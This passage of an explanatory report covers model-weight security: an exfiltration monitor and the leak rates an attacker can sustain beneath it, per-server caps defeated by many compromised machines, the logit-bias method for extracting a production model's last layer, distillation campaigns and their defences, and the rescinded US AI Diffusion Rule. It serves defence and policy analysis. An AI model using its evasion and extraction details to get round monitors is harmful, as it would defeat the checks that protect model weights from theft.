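Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how many odd tokens should trigger an investigation, but that threshold is hard to set. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured four models on honest servers and found that between 41 and 87 percent of answers contained at least one token that differed from the recomputation. Investigating every difference would therefore mean investigating a large share of honest answers. But a higher threshold could miss a patient attacker, who can keep each answer from looking unusual.

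Their solution is to keep a running score. They first measure how often honest answers contain differences of various sizes, paying special attention to those that rounding is unlikely to explain. The score starts at 1. After each new answer, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers do, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. On honest traffic the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for errors in the initial measurements, which gives a 1 percent chance of any false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. The monitor actually averages seven such scores, one for each size of difference.

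They simulated two kinds of attacker. The weaker one does not know the random numbers the server should use. The monitor caught this attacker in all 1,000 simulated streams for every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no alarms on honest traffic. For comparison, they adapted the earlier classifier to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. It missed every attack and raised a false alarm on every honest stream.

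Rinberg and colleagues never proposed that alarm rule, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. But the attack the rule missed carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, roughly 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the 16-bit maximum. The 0.5 percent figure therefore seems to depend on someone also acting on tokens that the classifier marks as merely suspicious.

The stronger attacker knows the random numbers and can imitate honest rounding errors more closely. Within 250 answers, the monitor always caught this attacker leaking 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B, but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers vary more. At a terabyte of text a day, or 250 billion tokens, the undetected leak would carry about 0.95 GB a day. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take nearly three years, or about nine months if they were compressed to a quarter of their size, but a monitor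 running that long would check far more than 250 answers.

Small secrets are another matter. A 256-bit encryption key needs about 8,400 tokens at that rate, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

All these tests used models far smaller than a frontier model. The limit on false alarms holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay similar to those in the initial measurements, so a company that often changes its software would have to keep repeating the measurements.

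### Traffic that doesn't fit under the cap

Developers regularly need to move whole models to make backups, open new data centres and install new versions at every site. At 63 kB per second each copy would take six months, so they need a faster route, and an attacker will look for it. The developer can encrypt the weights before sending them, require two people to approve each transfer, and open the connection only for as long as the copy takes. But Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup from a less secure system and then needs to get only the key past the cap.

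A network cap also does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A thief who walks out with a one-terabyte drive in ten minutes moves data at an average of 1.7 GB per second, about 26,000 times the six-month rate. Encrypted disks, searches at the door and guarded machines address this risk.

Caps on individual machines can provide very little protection if an intruder controls many of them. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server has its own cap of 63 kB per second, together they can send out a terabyte in 26 minutes. The developer has to limit the total data leaving all machines, including data sent through maintenance connections, log exports and the shared storage where training jobs leave their files. An intruder can also signal through the timing of replies. Sending replies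 at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths would reduce how much data can leak this way, but would slow the replies somewhat.

The cap affects researchers most, because they download logs, recordings of a model's internal activity and partly trained models, which can be large. A 20 GB file would take more than three and a half days to download at 63 kB per second. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people considering work in the field, reports that security teams at AI laboratories want stronger protection but try not to slow development. The guide lists new network protocols for inference servers among the work still to be done.

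A developer can reduce the friction by letting researchers analyse large files inside the protected network and take out only the results. Where that is impractical, researchers will ask for exceptions, and each exception raises r for anyone who takes over the account or machine that has it. In 2025 Anthropic said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its security controls and ways around them.

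## What a thief can still learn through an API

A cap on outgoing data limits what an intruder inside the developer's network can steal, but API customers receive the model's answers without breaking in. Each answer depends on the weights and carries a little information about them. With enough answers, a customer can calculate a few facts about the model or train another model to imitate it.

### What an API keeps back

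The weight file stays on the provider's servers, so an API customer cannot run the model elsewhere or change the weights to remove its refusals. The provider also sees every request and can check who the customer is, keep logs, refuse dangerous requests, limit heavy use and close the account. Someone running a stolen copy avoids these controls.

The US government can also cut off access. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, according to the National Law Review.

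Some providers also sell access for fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the API. The customer never receives the weights but can change them, which is part of what a thief wants. With the right examples, a customer could weaken the model's refusals, much as someone who had stolen the weights could. Through the API, though, the provider can still screen the examples, test the new version before making it available, and delete it later. Fine-tuning access is still riskier than access for inference alone, and a cautious provider might offer it only on weaker models.

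### How answers revealed a model's last layer

Model extraction means recovering a model's weights or architecture from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to recover exact weights from commercial language models this way. They recovered only the last layer, which is unusually exposed.

By the time a prompt reaches that layer, the model has reduced it to a list of h numbers, g. The length h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer is a table of weights W that turns g into one score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

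z = W g

A final step converts the scores z into probabilities. The vocabulary size l is much larger than the width h. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 8,192.

If a toy model has a width h of 2, a vocabulary of three tokens, and an output matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third token's score is always the sum of the first two. An outsider who collects scores from many prompts will find that they vary in only two independent ways, and can conclude that h = 2. With a real model, the outsider needs slightly more than h sets of scores, after which every new set is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding blurs the pattern slightly, but a standard calculation still shows a sharp drop in variation after the first h independent directions. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model used as a test, the drop came almost exactly at the true width of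 2,048.

The same scores reveal W itself, apart from one ambiguity. The calculation returns W G, where G is an unknown h × h table of numbers. No amount of further questioning settles what G is, because

W g = (W G)(G⁻¹ g),

so a model with the last layer W G, and a matching change to the earlier layers, would give identical answers.

Commercial APIs did not return raw scores. OpenAI's API gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to any token's score. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five next to the likeliest token, R. For each boosted token i, the API then returned y_i = z_i + B − s, and for R it returned y_R = z_R − s, where s is the same unknown number in both. Subtracting removes s:

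z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each request therefore revealed four scores relative to R. OpenAI's ada model had a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the whole layer took roughly

1,024 × 50,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 13 million requests,

in line with the researchers' figure of under 20 million.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
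| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that all five widths were right, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the three models with estimated costs.

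OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before publication to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can stop customers from using a logit bias and seeing probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. An attacker can still adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token and work out the scores from that. Removing the bias would stop this method, but honest customers use it to keep answers within a fixed format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that use. A provider can also add fake dimensions to the last layer, so that the model looks wider than it is.

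### Why the rest of the model stays hidden

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4 percent of the total.

The final layer was recoverable because only multiplication and addition separate it from the scores. Earlier layers pass their results through functions that bend or cut off the numbers, so an outsider can't solve for their weights with simple subtraction. Researchers have copied whole networks from their answers, but those networks were small and simple. They also accepted any number as input, so an attacker could change an input slightly and measure the effect, which isn't possible with a language model that accepts only whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than a single layer.

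Later in 2024, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* still listed only isolated parts that others had stolen from large language models, such as the last layer and the method for choosing tokens. The paper itself studies the theory of stealing much simpler models, including the hidden Markov models that early language software used. A method that works on those might not work on a modern model.

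If somebody found a better method of extracting weights from a model's answers, the price of those answers would not protect the weights. A token carries at most about 16 bits, or two bytes, so a thief would need at least 500 billion tokens to recover a terabyte of weights. At five dollars per million tokens, roughly the 2024 cost that RAND cited, those would cost $2.5 million. The true cost would be far higher, because most of each answer is predictable and reveals little about the weights, but a state could afford even a hundred times as much. RAND's experts gave only top-priority state operations a fair chance of making progress this way.

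### Distillation

In distillation, the distiller sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, the teacher, saves the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. This does not require recovering any weights. In the original technique, the student learned to match the teacher's probability for every possible token. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter article by a developer of the open model Olmo 3, points out that today's APIs don't expose enough information to do this. The student instead learns from the teacher's text.

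The student has its own weights and often a different architecture. It resembles the teacher only as far as its training examples and its own abilities allow, whereas a stolen file behaves exactly like the original. The distiller also needs a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it, while a thief can run the stolen file on one server. However, the distiller does not have to get past the defences around the weights.

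The most valuable material is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because it shows how the model solves a problem. Providers therefore try to hide it.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls distillation "illicit" when somebody does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission. It also warns that its safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. Whoever distils the model can add their own safeguards, but the original developer cannot make them do so.

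### The accusations of 2026

When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, OpenAI accused it of copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. In 2026, Google also published a report on distillation attempts.

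Anthropic has given the most detailed numbers. It made its first accusations in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). It published a longer list in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). All the figures below are Anthropic's own.

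| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Announced in February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the three companies together |
| Moonshot | Announced in February | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| MiniMax | Announced in February | Over 13 million | As above |
| Alibaba | April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
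| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The rows cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The second figure for Alibaba is much higher than the first, although the periods overlap. Traffic may have grown, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba later. Many of the exchanges were not training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for help with its own engineering.

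Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests, some containing passwords and surveillance data. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a reseller of American models through a shell company. Outsiders cannot check these attributions without Anthropic's logs.

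On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the general charge. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. It advises American companies on how to defend themselves but imposes no penalties.

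Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to the National Law Review's dates, Fable 5 was available for only a few days in June and about two weeks in July before Kimi K3 came out, so its answers could have influenced only the last stages of training.

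DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. After the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

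Critics have also called the American companies hypocritical, because they face accusations of training on books and websites without permission. That may weaken their moral case, but it is not evidence about whether the campaigns took place.

### How much the student learns

The US agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development. Interconnects, responding to Anthropic's February post, agreed that distillation helps but doubted that it was crucial.

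Part of the disagreement is about volume. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is a lot compared with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3, and enough to improve a model meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, by contrast, would have had a negligible effect. The September figures are much larger. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained

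151 million × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

So the February argument that DeepSeek's campaign was too small to matter no longer applies to the largest campaigns.

The newsletter's other objections do not depend on volume. Training on a better model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and researchers do not fully understand why, so using the answers well takes further research. The best models also learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards its successes. The model being trained has to generate those attempts itself, which uses most of the computing. A distiller with few chips therefore still lacks the computing power for this training, and cannot get it from Claude.

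Anthropic says its own experiments found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also reports that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If that is right, filtering dangerous topics out of the answers would not be enough to prevent this. But Anthropic published these claims without the set-up or scores, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

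The US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models in May 2026, and judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Distillation could produce such a gap, since developers can train on another model's outputs only after its release. Having fewer chips or learning from published research could also produce it, so comparing finished models can't show whether distillation was the cause.

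The defences that Anthropic introduced in 2026 may provide a better test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. If the defences work and distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. If the gap stays the same, either distillation mattered less than the agencies think or the companies found their training examples elsewhere.

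### Defences against distillation

Per-account limits do little to stop a distiller who has thousands of accounts. Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day across 3,500 accounts is about 860 per account, which an ordinary customer's coding program could also produce. Moonshot's forwarded requests averaged fewer than six per account per day. For the same reason, an output rate limit strict enough to protect the weights would still let through plenty of useful training examples.

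Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to one another and to the organisation behind them, using payment details, network addresses and patterns of use. It may ask suspicious customers to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. These checks burden honest customers with unusual habits, and they do not help when the distiller uses login details stolen from a real company.

Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning, so Claude's customers see a summary rather than the full text. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways around an earlier version of this protection. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot change the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may affect legitimate software that shortens long conversations or changes the available tools partway through, so some developers have had to rewrite their programs. Hidden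 reasoning also makes it harder for customers to see why the model reached a wrong answer.

Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that look for requests typical of distillation and block them. The company puts their false alarm rate below 0.1 percent. Even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 wrongful refusals in ten million honest requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so a customer may pay without receiving an answer.

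Early results look good. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the company's new methods had cut the data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic also gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic. But Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results rest on the company's internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold. A company can also count only the distillation it detects. If some distillers learned to look like ordinary customers, the measured total would fall while they kept collecting data.

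The US agencies recommend a more controversial defence, in which the provider subtly alters its answers when it suspects distillation. The distiller would then unknowingly train on worse examples. An honest customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers, and would receive no refusal that they could challenge.

In June, Anthropic announced that it would silently intervene in some requests about developing advanced language models, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports on his blog. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The interventions were not aimed at distillation, but researchers objected strongly to a model that might secretly give them poor answers. Anthropic apologised within days and promised that Fable 5 would instead switch openly to an older model, according to Willison. The company said it had chosen hidden safeguards because attackers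 can probe visible ones, which therefore take longer to build. The agencies' proposal faces the same trade-off between keeping customers' trust and hiding safeguards from attackers.

One company's defences can also send a distiller to another company. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because of its safeguards, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American laboratory's best model. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, American evaluators judged the resulting GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks so far. The agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts, which would help but would also mean that competitors exchange data about their customers.

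Providers cannot easily stop someone from buying transcripts of honest customers' conversations. The requests are genuine, so a classifier has nothing to detect. A developer could offer its best models only in its own products, not through the API, which would give it more control over how people use them. According to Interconnects, competition among APIs may push some companies to do this, but no leading laboratory will soon risk giving up an offering as fundamental as its API.

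## The US export rule of 2025 that required API-only access

In the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, since rescinded, limited where companies could keep the weights of the most advanced closed models, but put no new limits on foreign customers who used those models through an API.

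### Which weights needed a licence

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list the goods, software and technology that may need a licence to leave the United States. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). The rule added ECCN 4E091, the first American export control on model weights. This entry covered every value that a closed model learns during training that takes 10²⁶ operations or more. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and curating the training data did not.

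BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for capability, because more computing generally produces a better model. It thought controlling models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would achieve little, since companies already stored such models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. Training Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million for 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same cost per operation, training a model at the 10²⁶ threshold would cost about $98 million.

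Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and it judged that for the time being their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks. A company could also train an open model further and keep the result private without needing a licence, up to a limit. If N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, the limit on extra training was

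the larger of 2 × 10²⁵ and 0.25 × N.

With N at 4 × 10²⁶, for example, a company could add 10²⁶ operations.

N also set the exemption for closed models, which needed no licence if they were trained with fewer than N operations. BIS reasoned that nobody would divert such a model if they could download a better one for free. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, and the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could give technical opinions.

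### Who could receive them

The licence requirement applied to every country, but License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) removed it for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could receive controlled weights at secure sites in most of the world, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

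| Who would get access | What the developer needed |
|---|---|
| A company based in a listed country, at a site outside Macau and the embargoed countries | No licence, if the site met the security conditions |
| The same company, at a site in Macau or an embargoed country | A licence |
| A company based anywhere else | A licence, which BIS presumed it would refuse |
| The general public, because the developer publishes the weights | No licence |
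| A customer who uses the model through an API | Nothing new |

Where a company was headquartered mattered more than where it received the weights. A French bank could receive them at its data centre in Brazil without a licence, but a Brazilian bank needed one to receive them in Paris. BIS was inconsistent about when it would presume refusal. One passage of the rule's introduction applied the presumption to every licence application, and another applied it only to destinations outside the list. The regulation itself applied it to companies headquartered outside the list.

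Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The rule made an exception for permanent employees of companies based in listed countries, so an Indian engineer at an American laboratory could work on the weights without a licence.

Weights produced abroad could also fall under the rule, because BIS treated a data centre as a kind of factory and its chips as major components. A French developer that trained a large enough closed model in France on advanced Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company. Fine-tuning or compressing the model on other chips did not remove the control, although publishing the weights did.

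American cloud companies also had to treat it as a red flag if they trained a controlled model for a customer whose parent company was based outside the listed countries, even if the customer itself was an American subsidiary. BIS expected cloud companies to ask whether such customers meant to export the weights, and warned that the cloud companies might share responsibility for an illegal export.

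### The API-only clause and the other security conditions

The security conditions were in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. BIS wrote them for validated end users (VEUs), data centre companies that it approves to receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. Exception AIA applied paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the supplement to any site that received weights under the exception, whether or not the site belonged to a VEU.

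Under paragraph 8, a VEU could store controlled weights at facilities in the listed countries. It could also store them elsewhere, except in Macau and the embargoed countries, at a facility that a company from a listed country owned or operated, provided the facility met the requirements of the same three paragraphs by 15 January 2026.

As a baseline, paragraph 14 required data centres to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard security grade for cloud services used by the US government, plus nine further controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. Operators had to treat both the weights and any proprietary training techniques as information of the highest sensitivity, and to have mechanisms that detect and defeat hardware tampering. Core server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or a perimeter alarm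 system with a 15-minute response time.

Paragraph 18 required operators to vet everyone who could enter the data centre without an escort. They had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in one. They also needed a programme for detecting insider threats.

The API-only requirement was in paragraph 15(c). Operators had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. They had to examine every interface that led directly or indirectly to the weights, work out the output rate its legitimate purpose required, cap its output at that rate, and monitor the output. If someone could extract the weights in six months or less at the permitted rate, clause 15(c)(iii) required that the interface "must provide access only through a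 narrow, well-defined API". The clause gave inference and fine-tuning as example uses. Operators also had to review the API thoroughly and secure it against model extraction attacks.

The clause therefore controlled how people and programs could reach the weights at a particular site, not how many customers a developer could serve. Paragraph 7 allowed VEUs to provide API access, or to rent out computers for inference, unless the US government imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. It prohibited them from training a controlled model outside the listed countries without permission, but they could fine-tune one there using up to a quarter as many operations as the original training.

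These conditions look most like RAND's level SL3, which also relies on restricted interfaces and an insider-threat programme. Supplement No. 10 did not require confidential computing or hardware-enforced output caps, both of which RAND adds at SL4, so a program on the server could have enforced the caps and satisfied the wording. BIS also did not define "narrow".

### An American model in Warsaw

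Suppose an American developer wanted to serve Polish customers from a data centre near Warsaw. Its closed model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and was better than any open model, so ECCN 4E091 covered it. Poland belongs to NATO and the European Union, but it was not on the rule's list.

Copying the weights to Warsaw would have been an export. If the developer ran the site itself or used an American cloud company, it could have relied on Exception AIA. If a Polish company received the weights and ran the servers, the developer would have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. An American operator could apparently have rented a Polish building, since paragraph 8 accepted facilities that a company from a listed country either owned or operated.

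The developer would then have had to go through every connection at the site. The answers to ten million customers could carry out a one-terabyte model in less than two weeks, so their traffic would have to go through a narrow API. A remote login for repair engineers could stay an ordinary login if the developer capped it at, say, 20 kB per second, because extracting the weights would take

10¹² bytes ÷ 20,000 bytes per second = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

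or about 19 months. But an ordinary file transfer that exported logs at 1 MB per second could carry out the weights in 12 days. The developer would have had to slow it down or replace it with an API that returned only certain kinds of log entry.

Under the rule, a Polish bank could have used the model through the API without a licence, but the developer would have needed one to supply the weights. Some banks and ministries would rather run a model on their own servers than send their data to another company's. Such a customer might have chosen an open model instead, possibly a Chinese one, and the American developer would have lost the sale.

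### Why the government wanted the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security drew on assessments by the US intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security, which concluded that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The intelligence agencies also expected the models to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Anyone with the weights could more easily remove the safeguards against these uses.

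BIS justified its strict treatment of weights by arguing that a single leak could be permanent. If a terrorist organisation obtained a copy, it might keep the model's full abilities indefinitely, and nobody could reliably stop it from passing the copy on. BIS saw some risk in every copy abroad, even one held by a trusted company in an allied country. It also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and thought that weights would be easier to divert than chips.

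BIS accepted that developers might have to store weights abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that the United States would benefit if its companies kept their lead. It hoped that controlling where the weights were stored would let people almost everywhere use the models while giving the government time to study each generation before its weights spread.

This reasoning is strongest when the danger is a careless partner, because a licence requirement can stop an honest developer from sending weights to a company that would protect them badly. It does not stop thieves, because they do not apply for licences. Only the security conditions would have made theft harder, and a developer that kept all its weights in the United States did not have to meet them. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have ignored a well-guarded site in Warsaw and tried to steal a less secure copy in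 California.

### What critics objected to

Most public objections were about chips, which the same rule restricted far more broadly. Under ordinary licences, most countries outside the listed and embargoed groups could each receive advanced chips with a combined processing performance of up to 790 million units between 2025 and 2027. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), 12 million of these units correspond to about 750 H100s, so each country's limit was about 49,000 H100s, enough to train Grok 4 in about seven months.

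Nvidia said in January 2025 that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government was rushing out a major change days before a new president took office and without properly consulting the industry. It also feared that foreign competitors would take over the markets that American companies lost.

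The rule let companies ship chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, which would include most gaming hardware, to most of the world without a licence. A single buyer could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Companies with validated status could have built up the equivalent of about 316,000 H100s in a single country by 2027, and governments that gave security assurances could have doubled their national limit.

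The complaint about consultation is harder to answer, because BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. Companies had four months before most of the duties applied, and the Federal Register records 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). But a company planning a data centre would have had to act before knowing whether BIS would change the rule in response.

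BIS also seems to have counted only a small part of the cost. It expected the rule to lead to 800 additional submissions at just under 30 minutes each, or about 395 hours of paperwork for the whole industry. This total excludes the guards, dedicated servers, annual assessments and staff vetting.

Governments left off the list objected to being treated as less reliable than their neighbours. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on it, although the EU is a single market in which companies expect to move goods and data freely. The European Commission said the EU should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits. BIS had chosen countries based on whether they had taken steps to prevent diversion and whether their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not publish its assessment of each country, so Poland, which was not on the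 list, could not tell what it needed to change.

The Trump administration adopted many of these criticisms. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, reports that BIS blamed the framework for burdening industry, straining relations with "second tier" countries and stifling American innovation. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* notes that several prominent technology companies had criticised the rule for holding back American business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies, including Anthropic, publicly supported it.

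Under the rule, a developer could publish a powerful model for the whole world, including China, but could not give the same file privately to a bank in Warsaw without a licence. BIS reasoned that thousands of researchers and small companies can benefit from a published model, while a private copy benefits one customer. It also promised to keep monitoring the risks of open models. But a foreign developer that trained a controlled model on American chips could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights, defeating the rule's purpose of keeping them from spreading. Few companies would give up the income from a model that cost $100 million to avoid an export licence, but a government that financed one might.

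### How the threshold would have aged

Estimates of training compute since January 2025 suggest that the threshold would have covered some of the models it was meant for. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4 at five times the limit and Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max at less than a sixth of it, so the rule would not have covered Qwen3-Max. An outside regulator would have to rely on developers, who would know their own totals, to report them.

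Better training methods also weaken any fixed threshold. If they still halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, a developer in November 2026 could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 with only

10²⁶ ÷ 2^(22/8) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

BIS could accept some of this because it wanted to control only the frontier and expected foreign developers to reach the level just behind it anyway. Distillation is a more serious problem because a student model can come close to the frontier with much less training than its teacher needed. The rule did not count the work of collecting training data, so a developer could have argued that generating answers with the teacher did not count either. Clause 15(c)(iii) required protection against model extraction attacks, but BIS did not say whether it meant only the recovery of weights or also imitation of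 the model's behaviour.

The exemption for weaker closed models might also have covered too few models. BIS described it as covering models less powerful than the best open one, but the wording compared training operations rather than abilities. If a developer could match the best open model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the exemption's cutoff, N, would be below the basic threshold, and the exemption would apply to no controlled model. A closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would still need a licence even if it was worse than the best open model. Grok 4 may already be in this position, since Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scores about as well as the best closed models from the end of 2025.

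A capability test would avoid both errors but would be harder to apply. Benchmarks give conflicting results, developers can train for them, and a company needs to know before it builds a data centre whether its next model will need a licence. With a compute threshold, a developer can tell before training starts whether a model will need a licence, which may be why lawmakers still use it.

### How the rule ended

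The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime. The deadline for the API-only clause was eight months away, since sites had until January 2026 to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

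The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, because a press release cannot remove a regulation. Another administration could in principle have started to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. A developer planning a site in Poland, for example, had to choose between adopting security measures that no official was asking for and risking that one might ask for them later.

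In an earlier attempt to settle the matter, BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review in February 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the framework and issue a more streamlined one. BIS withdrew the draft in March without a public explanation.

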